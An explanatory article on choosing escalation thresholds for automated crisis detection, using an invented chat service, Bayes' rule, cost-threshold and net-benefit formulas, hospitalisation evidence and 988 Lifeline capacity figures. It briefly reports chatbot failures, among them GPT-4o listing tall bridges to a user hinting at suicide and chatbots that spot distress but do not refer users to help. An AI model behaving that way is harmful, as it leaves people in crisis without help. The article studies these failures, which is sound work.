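# Setting escalation thresholds when human backup capacity is limited

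## What an escalation threshold decides

An escalation threshold is the level of estimated risk at which an automated system passes a case to a person. Chat services use such thresholds to identify users who may be about to harm themselves or someone else. Hospitals use them to decide which patients' readings should bring a nurse to the bedside, and security teams use them to decide which alerts an analyst should open. The software works in much the same way in each setting. It gives every case a risk score, which is an estimate of the probability that the case is an emergency. If the score is at or above the threshold, the software escalates the case to a responder, who may be a counsellor, nurse, reviewer or police officer and can act on it. Otherwise, the software continues without human help.

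A threshold that is too high leaves people in danger with only a machine to talk to, while one that is too low sends responders cases that do not need them. The second error is serious because responders are usually scarce. A counsellor who is spending half an hour with someone in no danger cannot pick up the next call, which may come from someone who is in danger.

### An invented service

A hypothetical chat service has 100,000 conversations a day, of which 100 are emergencies, meaning the person needs a responder. The base rate, the share of all cases that are emergencies, is 0.1%. The system cannot identify exactly which 100 they are, but its scores sort the conversations into four bands. For simplicity, every conversation within a band has the same score.

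| Band | Risk score | Conversations a day | Emergencies among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 80 | 40 |
| B | 0.15 | 200 | 30 |
| C | 0.04 | 500 | 20 |
| D | about 0.0001 | 99,220 | 10 |

A threshold of 0.50 escalates only band A. Lowering it to 0.15 adds band B, and lowering it to 0.04 adds band C.

| Bands escalated | Escalations a day | Emergencies caught | False alarms | Emergencies missed | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
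|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 50% |
| A and B | 280 | 70 | 210 | 30 | 70% | 25% |
| A to C | 780 | 90 | 690 | 10 | 90% | 11.5% |

Sensitivity, which engineers often call recall, is the share of emergencies that the system escalates. At a threshold of 0.15, it escalates 70 out of 100. Positive predictive value, which engineers often call precision, is the share of escalations that are real emergencies. At the same threshold, that is 70 out of 280, or 25%. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces positive predictive value.

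The averages in the last column don't show how sharply the number of escalations per additional emergency rises as the policy widens. Adding band B means 200 more escalations for 30 more emergencies, or about seven escalations for each one. Adding band C means 500 more for 20, or 25 for each. A manager who sees a predictive value of 11.5% for the widest policy might not notice that only 4% of the band C cases are emergencies.

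No sensible threshold would catch the ten emergencies in band D, because responders would have to take all 100,000 conversations. Real services have cases like these partly because people in danger do not always say so. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a message mentioned a lost job and then asked which bridges in New York were taller than 25 metres. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, replied with a list of bridges. Most AI systems also have no access to a person's past behaviour, although past behaviour, especially an earlier suicide attempt, is the strongest predictor of suicide, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI. Moving the threshold solves neither problem, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and only better scores can reduce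 both at once.

The scores in the example are also calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies: of the 200 conversations with a score of 0.15, 30 (15%) are emergencies. A system could rank all four bands correctly and still be miscalibrated. If it gave band B a score of 0.06, a threshold of 0.10, which ought to include band B, would leave the band's 30 emergencies without a responder. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes a similar fault in ChatGPT: some content got past its filters, usually because a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) underestimated how severe it was. OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds in response. Those thresholds governed the blocking of text rather than calls to a human, but in both uses an underestimated score can leave a serious case below the threshold. The alternative is to correct the scores themselves,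 which takes more work but makes it possible to treat a score of 0.15 as a 15% chance when weighing one case against another.

### Why rare emergencies produce many false alarms

In the example, the policy that covers bands A to C is quite accurate, even though almost nine in ten of its escalations are wrong. It escalates only 690 of the 99,900 conversations a day that are not emergencies, or 0.7%. It also escalates 90% of the emergencies, but emergencies are so rare that the 690 mistaken escalations far outnumber the correct ones.

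The general relation is Bayes' rule. Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the share of non-emergencies that the system escalates by mistake. Then

positive predictive value = (*s* × *b*) / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

With *s* = 0.9, *f* = 0.0069 and *b* = 0.001, the predictive value is 11.5%. If the same system, with the same *s* and *f*, worked on a crisis forum where 1% of conversations were emergencies, its predictive value would be about 57%. The difference comes entirely from the population, so a predictive value measured in one service is a poor guide to the same classifier's predictive value in another.

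OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes a medical comparison, noting that if a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the test correctly identifies 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Among a million people, it flags 99 of the 100 who have the disease and 9,999 who do not.

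Base rates in real chat services are about this low. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. For possible signs of psychosis or mania, the figures were 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. The company warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improved, since small differences in measurement have a large effect when events are this rare. The base rate is also lower for single messages than for a person's whole week of use, so, other things equal, a threshold applied to single messages will produce more false alarms for each real case.

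None of these percentages counts emergencies in the sense used here, because an indicator of suicidal intent is only a reason to look more closely. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Nearly every escalation would be a false alarm if "emergency" meant a death that would otherwise follow, but many more would be real if it means a person who needs to talk to a counsellor tonight. A service has to settle this definition before it can measure anything. Clinicians also disagree about how far to go in assigning risk levels. Saltz and Leibowicz report concerns that someone labelled "low-risk" may soon act on thoughts they never voiced, and that someone labelled "high-risk" may no longer be in acute distress and may come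 to harm in the mental health system. People also move towards crisis and back, sometimes within a single conversation, so a score from ten messages ago may already be out of date.

### What an escalation can be

How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system does when a score crosses the threshold. The lightest response is to show a phone number. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, describes this approach in *Protecting well being of users*. A classifier scans conversations, and when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, a banner points the user to helplines and trained professionals. The classifier also flags fictional scenarios about suicide, which is tolerable because the false alarm only shows a banner to someone writing fiction.

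Displaying a crisis line's number takes no responder's time unless the person calls, and many people do not. Ajmani and colleagues note that crisis hotlines reduce immediate risk for those who call, but that few people use them when the number appears out of context. Those who do call join another organisation's queue. In the United States this is often the 988 Lifeline, the national crisis line, whose centres were sent about 19.1 million calls, texts and chats between July 2022 and September 2025, according to the GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress. Claude may also offer a digital safety plan, which Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes as a short personal plan for getting through moments when thoughts of suicide come up. The plan takes no responder's time and is not strictly an escalation, because the case stays with the software and the user.

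A live transfer is far more demanding because it occupies a counsellor for the whole conversation. Clinicians call it a "warm handoff" when one provider directly connects a person to a higher level of care, and Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which this worked significantly better than electronic referral for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A former emergency dispatcher, writing for Police1, suggests that a chatbot could offer to connect the user to a crisis counsellor, who would receive a short summary and then decide whether to keep talking, send a mobile crisis team or call 911. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no large AI company that passed self-harm cases straight to human support rather than referring the user elsewhere.

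Human review is less visible to the user, but it still takes up people's time. When ChatGPT's automated systems flag possible violence, a contextual review follows. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that this review assesses whether the user has broken the rules or may carry out an attack, whether the case needs a more detailed human review, or whether it can be given low priority. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

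Alerting a friend or relative reduces the need for paid responders, but it still takes staff time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a scheme in which an adult user names someone in advance, and that person has a week to accept. If the automated system later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, a small team of trained reviewers examines the situation before any message goes out. OpenAI aims to finish that review in under an hour. Reviewers therefore spend time on every alert and on every false alarm they stop. The scheme also helps only people who set it up beforehand, and Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that the setup may be a challenge for someone already in crisis.

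Sending the police is the most serious response. It takes officers away from other calls, and a mistaken visit can hurt the person it was meant to protect. From July to September 2026, OpenAI referred more than 200 cases of possible violence to the authorities. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company did not give the number of users or conversations behind that figure, or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot calculate the sensitivity or predictive value of the process.

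A system can recognise a crisis and still fail to act on it. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often did not refer users to help. Parental alerts can fail too. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, and received no alerts. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) gives the overall count and notes that OpenAI disputed the findings. Two in 450 would measure sensitivity only if every prompt warranted an alert. But for a parent, getting no alert after a child explicitly discusses suicide is a missed emergency, whether the score was too low, the threshold was too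 high or the alert was never sent.

### Two hundred cases a day

In the invented service, an escalation is a live transfer to a counsellor that takes 30 minutes. The counsellors can take 200 transfers a day, or 100 hours of work. Escalating bands A to C would produce 780 transfers a day, or 390 hours of work, nearly four times what the staff can do. They therefore cannot carry out the policy with the best sensitivity in the table.

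If all 780 cases were escalated and the counsellors took them in order of arrival, regardless of score, they would reach about a quarter of the cases, including on average about 23 of the 90 emergencies. Escalating band A alone would reach 40 emergencies. But neither of the narrower policies matches the counsellors' capacity, because band A fills only 80 of the 200 places, and bands A and B together exceed the limit by 80.

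To find a threshold that fits, a service first weighs the harm of a missed emergency against the harm of a false alarm. A short formula turns that comparison into the threshold the service would want if it had unlimited responders. The service then works out how many escalations its responders can handle and combines the two results into a working threshold. It needs to adjust that threshold for growing queues, responders who have heard too many false alarms, differences in urgency and the limits of outside agencies. Finally, it tests the threshold, and the testing has to include a review of conversations that the system never escalated.

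## Weighing a missed emergency against a false alarm

Suppose for now that the chat service has enough counsellors to take every transfer. It still should not transfer everyone, because a false alarm does some harm even when nobody else is waiting. The cost threshold comes from comparing this harm with the good an escalation does in a real emergency.

### Deriving the cost threshold

Let *p* be the calibrated risk score of a conversation. Let *B* be the harm that escalation averts if the conversation is an emergency, and *C* the harm that escalation causes if it is not. If the service escalates many conversations with the same score, a share *p* of them gain *B* each and the remaining share, 1 − *p*, lose *C* each. The average gain per conversation is

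*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Escalation does more good than harm when this is positive, which means that *pB* must exceed (1 − *p*)*C*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters, so a service can set *C* at 1 and ask how many false alarms it would accept to help in one real emergency. If the answer is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or just under 2%.

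The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published the formula in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) derives it from four possible outcomes: the patient either has the disease or does not, and the doctor either treats or does not. The benefit is how much better off treatment leaves a patient with the disease, and the harm is how much worse off it leaves a patient without it. The threshold is 1/(1 + benefit/harm), which is equivalent to *C*/(*B* + *C*).

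Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added the option of a diagnostic test, which produces two thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and tests first in between. A chat service has a similar test if a reviewer can read the conversation before anyone contacts the user. Suppose that a review is always right, takes no time and counts as a loss of 0.2 units. With *B* = 50 and *C* = 1, a review is better than doing nothing when 50*p* exceeds 0.2, or at scores above 0.4%. An immediate transfer is better than a review only above 80%, where false alarms are too rare to justify checking for them. Real reviewers make mistakes, and the person waits while they read, so the middle range is narrower in practice. Even so, a review that takes little effort can be worthwhile at scores well below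 the 2% that a transfer requires.

Two other fields arrived at the same rule. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar and human perception, starts from the strength of the evidence: how many times more likely the observed messages are in an emergency than in an ordinary conversation. With *b* as the base rate, the service should escalate when this likelihood ratio exceeds

((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*C* / *B*).

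If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm and 0.1% of conversations are emergencies, escalation is justified only when the messages are at least about 20 times as likely in an emergency as otherwise. On a crisis forum where 1% of conversations are emergencies, they need to be only about twice as likely. By Bayes' rule, both cases correspond to a 1/51 probability of an emergency. A threshold on calibrated probabilities can therefore stay the same when the base rate changes, but a threshold on the strength of the evidence has to change.

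The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked on machines that read printed characters and could "reject" a doubtful character instead of guessing. His rule was to reject when the probability of a wrong guess exceeded the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. In a chat service, the software's guess is that nobody needs a responder, and *p* is the probability that this guess is wrong. If every handover carries a loss of 1 and an unattended emergency a loss of 51, the service should hand over when *p* exceeds 1/51. This matches the earlier threshold, because a handover that prevents a loss of 51 and adds a loss of 1 has a net benefit of 50. Applied this way, Chow's rule assumes that the person who takes over always gets the case right.

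### How much rests on the ratio

The invented service can try three values of *B*, keeping *C* at 1.

| Harm averted per emergency (*B*) | Cost threshold | Bands that qualify | Transfers a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | A and B | 280 |
| 50 | 2.0% | A to C | 780 |
| 500 | 0.2% | A to C | 780 |

Lowering *B* from 50 to 10 avoids 500 transfers a day and leaves 20 more emergencies without a counsellor. Raising it from 50 to 500 changes nothing, because no conversation in the example has a score between 0.2% and 2%. Real scores vary more smoothly, so a tenfold increase in the ratio would normally lead to many more transfers.

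Still, a service does not need to know the ratio exactly. Band C qualifies at any ratio of 24 or more, and band D does not qualify until the ratio is close to 10,000. Two managers who put the ratio at 30 and at 3,000 would therefore run the same policy. A manager who put it at 10 would run a different one, because band C would not qualify.

### Net benefit and decision curves

The cost threshold applies to one conversation at a time. To compare whole policies, or two competing classifiers, analysts use net benefit, which puts the emergencies caught and the false alarms on a single scale. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, give the formula. With *N* cases in all and a threshold of *t*,

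net benefit = (true positives / *N*) − (false positives / *N*) × (*t* / (1 − *t*)).

The last factor, *C*/*B*, is the weight of a false alarm relative to a missed emergency. When *B* is 50 times *C*, each false alarm cancels one fiftieth of a caught emergency. Escalating bands A to C catches 90 emergencies and raises 690 false alarms among 100,000 conversations, so its net benefit is 0.0009 − 0.0069 × 1/50 = 0.000762, or 76.2 per 100,000. The policy is worth as much as one that caught 76.2 emergencies a day with no false alarms.

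| Policy | Net benefit per 100,000 at *B* = 10 | At *B* = 50 | At *B* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 36 | 39.2 | 39.9 |
| A and B | 49 | 65.8 | 69.6 |
| A to C | 21 | 76.2 | 88.6 |
| Escalate everything | −9,890 | −1,898 | −99.8 |

A decision curve is a finer version of this table. It plots the net benefit of each policy or classifier against the threshold, with "treat everyone" and "treat no one" included for comparison. Vickers and Elkin introduced the method in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They assumed that the probability at which a patient would opt for treatment indicates how that patient weighs the two errors. The best choice has the highest curve across all the thresholds that reasonable people might hold.

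Often no option is best at every threshold. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg imagine 100 men with a raised result on a screening test for prostate cancer, 25 of whom have an aggressive tumour. Using a new blood marker, doctors would biopsy 72 of the men and find 22 of the tumours. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, where using the marker scores 16.4 per 100 men and biopsying everyone scores 16.7. Above a threshold of about 11%, using the marker is better. The marker therefore helps patients who are more reluctant to have a biopsy and slightly harms those who are most worried about cancer.

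Net benefit also falls when scores are miscalibrated. If the chat classifier gave band B a score of 0.06 instead of 0.15, it would still rank all four bands correctly, so a measure of ranking alone would not reveal the error. But at *B* = 10, band B would drop below the 9.1% threshold, and net benefit would fall from 49 to 36. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a model whose predictions have been divided by ten. A patient with a 40% risk of cancer is told that the risk is 4% and declines a biopsy.

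### How much good a response does

*B* is the part of an emergency's harm that a responder prevents, not the total harm. If an unattended emergency does 500 units of harm, *B* is 500 when a transfer prevents all of it, 50 when it prevents a tenth, and 10 when it prevents a fiftieth. The three rows of the first table could therefore describe the same emergency with three different responses.

Vickers and colleagues give a medical example in which a drug meant to prevent heart attacks causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, only patients with a risk of at least 10% should take it. If it lowers the risk by a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%, because a more effective treatment is worth giving to patients at lower risk.

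In suicide prevention, the benefit of a response is often less certain than the level of risk. *Effect of offering care management or online dialectical behavior therapy skills training*, by Simon, Shortreed and colleagues, describes a trial of 18,882 outpatients who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. Between 2015 and 2018, four American health systems randomly assigned them to an offer of care management, an offer of online training in skills for handling distress, or usual care alone. The NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) reports that care management did not reduce self-harm and that people offered the skills training had a significantly higher risk of it. These were low-intensity outreach programmes, and a live conversation with a counsellor during a crisis may work quite differently.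 But the trial gives reason not to assume that *B* is large, or even positive, just because people are at high risk.

*B* also may not be largest where the score is highest. Kessler and colleagues point out in *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* (2020) that existing treatments don't necessarily help the highest-risk patients most. They suggest building separate models to predict who will benefit from which treatment. A chat service that uses a single *B* for every emergency ignores such differences, but it may have no choice if it has little data on outcomes.

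The threshold also depends on the response. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (Seyedsalehi and Fazel, 2024) describes an economic study in which Ross and colleagues estimated how accurate a prediction model must be to justify its cost in American primary care. Safety planning and follow-up phone calls were cost-effective if 0.8% of the patients flagged would otherwise attempt suicide, or if 0.07% would die by it. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which takes far more staff time, the figures were 1.7% and 0.2%. These figures are averages for everyone flagged, so the matching thresholds for flagging a patient would be lower.

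*Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) revives an old argument for giving up on risk scores altogether. It cites a 1983 study by the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred in the low-risk group. It concludes that services should offer a decent standard of care to all patients instead of choosing whom to help by risk. Seyedsalehi and Fazel reply that nobody can call a predictive value too low without saying what will happen to the people flagged. The cost formula supports their reply. If 3.7% of predictions are right, acting on them does more good than harm whenever *B* is more than about 26 times *C*, which is plausible for a phone call and much less so for a hospital bed. But the formula does not address the suicides in the low-risk group. Seyedsalehi and Fazel also concede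 that, to their knowledge, no suicide prediction model had undergone a prospective study of its effect on patients.

Djulbegovic and Hozo's team warn against counting an outcome twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. Making this mistake when estimating *B* can shift the threshold tenfold. Suppose that one in ten of the emergencies in the chat service would lead to a suicide attempt, and that a transfer averts 500 units of harm in each of those cases and none in the others, so *B* averages 50 over all emergencies. If the engineers retrain the classifier to predict attempts instead of emergencies, a band C conversation that used to score 4% scores 0.4%. The correct *B* is then 500, which puts the threshold at 0.2%. If the service keeps *B* at 50, it counts the one-in-ten chance twice, the threshold stays at 2%, and the service wrongly stops transferring band C conversations.

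### What a false alarm does to the person

Unlike a helpline banner, a compulsory hospital stay can cause a person to lose their job, home or trust in doctors, and it may not make them safer.

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examined 16,630 evaluations for involuntary hospitalisation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, between June 2014 and the end of 2023. All the patients were adults under 65 going through the process for the first time. Doctors try to hospitalise the people in most danger, so simply comparing patients who were hospitalised with those who went home would be misleading. But the next available emergency doctor usually took each case, and doctors near the lenient end hospitalised 64% of the people they saw, while those near the strict end hospitalised 93%. The study could therefore compare similar patients who happened to see different doctors.

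The results apply to judgment calls, the estimated 43% of patients whom some doctors would have hospitalised and others would have released. Without hospitalisation, about 1.1% of this group would have died by suicide or overdose within three months. Hospitalisation nearly doubled that risk, adding 1.0 percentage points. It also raised the share charged with a violent crime from 3.3% to 5.9%. Employment and earnings fell, and more people who had not recently used a homeless shelter began to use one. These changes may explain part of the harm.

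The findings are preliminary and come from one county with a high rate of hospitalisation. They do not apply to patients whom every doctor would have kept, but a change in threshold affects the borderline cases. For the judgment calls in this study, *B* seems to have been negative on average, so lowering a threshold to send more such people to hospital would be a mistake.

Other evidence suggests that hospital care does help some people in more immediate danger. The review *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes an analysis of US Veterans Health Administration records. Among patients who had attempted suicide within the past day, those who were hospitalized had a lower risk of another attempt over the next 12 months. The analysts found no such reduction among patients who had only had suicidal thoughts or whose attempt was two to seven days old. Unlike the Pennsylvania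 study, this one had nothing close to random assignment, so unrecorded differences between the patients could account for some of the pattern.

Police visits are less common than many people fear. The 988 Lifeline advises its counsellors to contact emergency services only when harm is imminent or under way and they cannot agree a less invasive plan with the person. It says under 2% of calls involve emergency services. According to CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?*, data from the organisation that runs the line suggest that about 1% of callers get an involuntary rescue. Yet a Pew survey cited in Crime and Justice News' *Calling 988 In Mental Health Crisis Rarely Prompts 'Emergency Rescue'* found that around one in five adults worry about what might happen if they called. In a much smaller survey of hotline users reported by Mad in America, a site critical of mainstream psychiatry, 20 of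 43 respondents named police intervention or violence as a risk. Respondents described possible consequences such as losing a job, expulsion from school and unwanted contact with abusive relatives.

This kind of fear can also reduce the number of emergencies a service can detect. Ursula Whiteside, a clinical psychologist interviewed in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), said that many people are afraid to admit to suicidal thoughts because they expect to be judged, treated differently or lose control over their choices. Clark College's *Strategies to reduce likelihood of involuntary intervention* suggests that people who contact 988 or a similar line could avoid mentioning self-harm or suicidal thoughts, or use a burner phone. If someone withholds the same information from a chatbot, the classifier has less evidence of risk, and a real emergency may end up in band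 D.

A service can include this effect in *C*. Suppose that for every 50 unwanted interventions, one person hides a later emergency and so loses the 50 units of help that an escalation would have brought. Each false alarm then does one extra unit of harm, so *C* rises from 1 to 2 and the cost threshold rises from 2% to 3.8%. Band C, with its score of 4%, is only just above it. If the figure is one in 1,000, the threshold barely changes. The surveys do not measure this rate, so a service would have to ask its own users. The rate probably depends as much on what people believe will happen to them as on what does happen, so a service that explains clearly when it will call someone, and keeps to it, may lower *C* without changing the classifier. Consent should also help, for example when a user has chosen the friend who will receive the alert.

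### Asking clinicians and users

Evidence on outcomes will not settle how bad a frightening and unnecessary visit is compared with a missed chance to help, so someone has to ask. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg asked doctors how many biopsies they would do to find one aggressive cancer. The urologist in their example would do ten, which gives a threshold of 10%, but can imagine colleagues acting at 6% or 7%. He would not go below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies lead to an infection, and he expects few patients to refuse a biopsy if their risk is over 20%. A range such as 5% to 20% is enough to draw a decision curve.

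The equivalent question for a counsellor is how many conversations she would take to reach one person in an emergency. If she answers 51, the threshold is 2%. The question has to refer to the conversations least likely to be emergencies, such as those in band C, not the whole caseload.

Clinicians already weigh harms in roughly this way. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that they may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested the idea on 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. Each read six cases, three about a blood clot in the lung and three about leukaemia, with different balances of benefit and harm. Fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank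 relative to the harm, as the threshold model predicts. But a model that combined the threshold calculation with intuition and anticipated regret matched their decisions better than the calculation alone, even though the researchers had told them in the first case of each set when treatment was justified.

Fear of regret can lead people to set a threshold that doesn't serve the person at risk. A counsellor may dread one missed emergency that ends in an inquest much more than 50 pointless transfers that nobody will remember. Institutions have a similar incentive. The review of suicide after hospitalisation describes concerns that some institutions use risk assessment mainly to manage their own liability, and admit patients who may not clearly benefit. A company that counts lawsuits over missed cases in *B* but leaves out the harm of unwanted police visits will set a low threshold that protects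 the company.

For this reason, users should have a say in the ratio too. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) collected 210 survey responses and 26 interviews from people who had been through mental health crises, because research and hotline policy so often omit their views. An advocacy group's survey is better at showing which harms people experience than how common they are, but a service that has never asked its users cannot know which harms to count in *C*. Users will also disagree. In the formula of Djulbegovic and Hozo's team, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has twice the threshold. A chat service could account for some of this disagreement by asking people in advance how they would want it to respond, though their wishes may change in a crisis.

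### Whether the two errors can share a scale

Some people reject this weighing altogether. They would say that a death and an unwanted phone call are not different amounts of the same thing, and that avoiding any number of unwanted calls could not justify accepting a death. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended a view of this kind in 1998 with the example of a man trapped under equipment in a television station and in severe pain. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon held that they should do so however many people are watching, because the viewers' small disappointments do not add up to a reason for leaving him there.

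Applied strictly to escalation, that principle would require a counsellor for every conversation in band D, almost 100,000 a day, for the sake of ten emergencies. Few people would go that far. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that societies already trade a few deaths for a great deal of convenience, since a lower speed limit would save lives and most people do not demand one. Scanlon's defenders can answer that a driver accepts a tiny risk in return for a benefit, which is different from leaving an identified man in pain. A service choosing a threshold is in a position closer to the driver's, because it does not know which people in band D are in danger.

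Any escalation threshold implies how much worse a missed emergency is than a false alarm, whether or not anyone has thought about it. A service that escalates when the estimated probability of an emergency reaches *t* treats a missed emergency as (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is 24 at a threshold of 4% and about six at 15%. At 50%, a common default in classification software, the two errors count equally, which hardly anyone would defend for suicide risk. Since the ratio affects who gets help even when it is unstated, it is better to state it so that counsellors, users and regulators can dispute it.

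This reply does not prove that lives and inconvenience can be measured on the same scale. A manager who chose 15% because the staff could cope with it never judged a miss to be six times as bad as a false alarm, even though 15% implies that ratio. A service can also avoid choosing a ratio by fixing an acceptable rate of missed emergencies, as trauma systems do, but the implied ratio then changes with how common emergencies are. In the invented service, a rule of catching 90% of emergencies means accepting a ratio of at least 24. If emergencies became ten times rarer and the classifier were otherwise the same, the same rule would imply a ratio of about 240, even though nobody had decided that misses were ten times worse.

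The objection is also weaker than it looks because false alarms, like missed emergencies, often put lives at risk. The Pennsylvania study found extra deaths among people whom doctors hospitalised on a judgment call, and a person who learns from a false alarm to hide suicidal thoughts may die for lack of help.

### The price of a responder's time

The formula handles a further harm of false alarms badly, because setting *C* at 1 gives half an hour of a counsellor's time the same value at every hour. At four in the morning, with three counsellors free and nobody waiting, a false alarm takes very little help away from anyone else. On a busy evening, it may take up the half hour that someone in band A needed. The real value of that time is the benefit lost elsewhere, which economists call a shadow price, and it rises with the number of people waiting. Each extra false alarm may also make responders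 less attentive to the next call.

Standard net benefit has the same weakness, since it counts every emergency a policy flags as a benefit, whether or not anyone is free to respond. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) shows that the benefit a hospital can achieve from a model for intensive care admissions shrinks when only three beds are available. The invented service has the same problem at all three ratios. Even with *B* as low as 10, the cost threshold sends 280 transfers a day to counsellors who can take 200.

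## Measuring how many escalations responders can take

The counsellors in the invented service can take 200 transfers a day. That is less than half the number obtained by dividing their paid hours by the length of a conversation, because people in crisis arrive at uneven intervals and cannot wait long. Crisis lines have dealt with this problem for decades, and the large American ones publish figures that show how to measure capacity and how those measurements can mislead.

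### What crisis lines count

The 988 Lifeline cannot easily count its counsellors, because more than 200 independent centres employ them. SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the line, judges capacity by results instead. It mainly tracks how many people make contact, what share of them reach a counsellor, and how long they wait for an answer, according to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026).

Demand for the 988 Lifeline has grown quickly. GAO's *National Crisis and Support Hotlines* (2026) reports that people contacted it about 7.4 million times in the year to September 2025, 23% more than in the year before. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026)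 gives a smaller rise of 11.5% for the first quarter of 2026 as a whole. Unless the centres hire at the same pace, they have less capacity each year for people sent by chatbots.

Calls, texts and chats put very different loads on the line. The table uses GAO's figures, and its answer rates and waits are ranges of monthly values from October 2024 to September 2025. The last row is volume multiplied by conversation length, assuming counsellors answer every contact and handle one at a time.

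| | Calls | Texts | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts in September 2025 | 460,264 | 119,747 | 92,936 |
| Answer rate | 89–90% | 95–99% | 77–95% |
| Average time to answer | about 30 seconds | about 1–9 minutes | about 1–5 minutes |
| Average conversation | 14 minutes | 53 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Counsellor hours needed in September 2025 | 107,000 | 106,000 | 46,000 |

Texts made up only 18% of contacts but needed about as many hours as calls, which made up 68%. Texts take longer because people pause between replies. Some counsellors handle a second conversation during the pauses, which lowers the actual hours needed but may not reduce them by much. On the Veterans Crisis Line, a separate service for veterans and serving military personnel, only 5% of texts went to a responder who was also handling another text or chat. A chatbot company that hands users over by text should expect each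 handover to take far more of a counsellor's time than a phone call would.

Differences between states are just as large. 988 Lifeline's *In-State KPI Report July 2026* (2026) covers about 500,000 calls. Centres in the caller's own state answered 86% of them, callers abandoned 9%, and the other 5% went to national backup centres, which generally take over when nobody local has answered within two minutes. Rhode Island answered 99% of its calls, after an average of 1.6 seconds, while Texas answered 68%, after an average of 49 seconds. The gap was wider for texts and chats, with states' answer rates ranging from about 6% to about 95% in September 2025.

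Answered callers in Texas waited an average of 49 seconds, but 19% of callers hung up and another 13% went to the national backup. The average covers only answered calls, and the two-minute rule limits how long a caller can wait for a local counsellor. It also excludes time spent choosing a service from the menu, according to SAMHSA's *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*. State answer rates make the service look worse than it is, because they exclude callers whom the national backup picks up. Some people hang up because they have changed their minds or lost their connection, so an abandoned call is not always a failure of capacity. Nationally, about 9% of contacts ended without an answer in 2025, compared with 30% before the 988 number came into use, according to KFF's *Demand for 988 Continues to Grow at Third Anniversary*. To know how its responders are coping, a service needs both the waiting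 time and the abandonment rate, because either one can look good while the other is bad.

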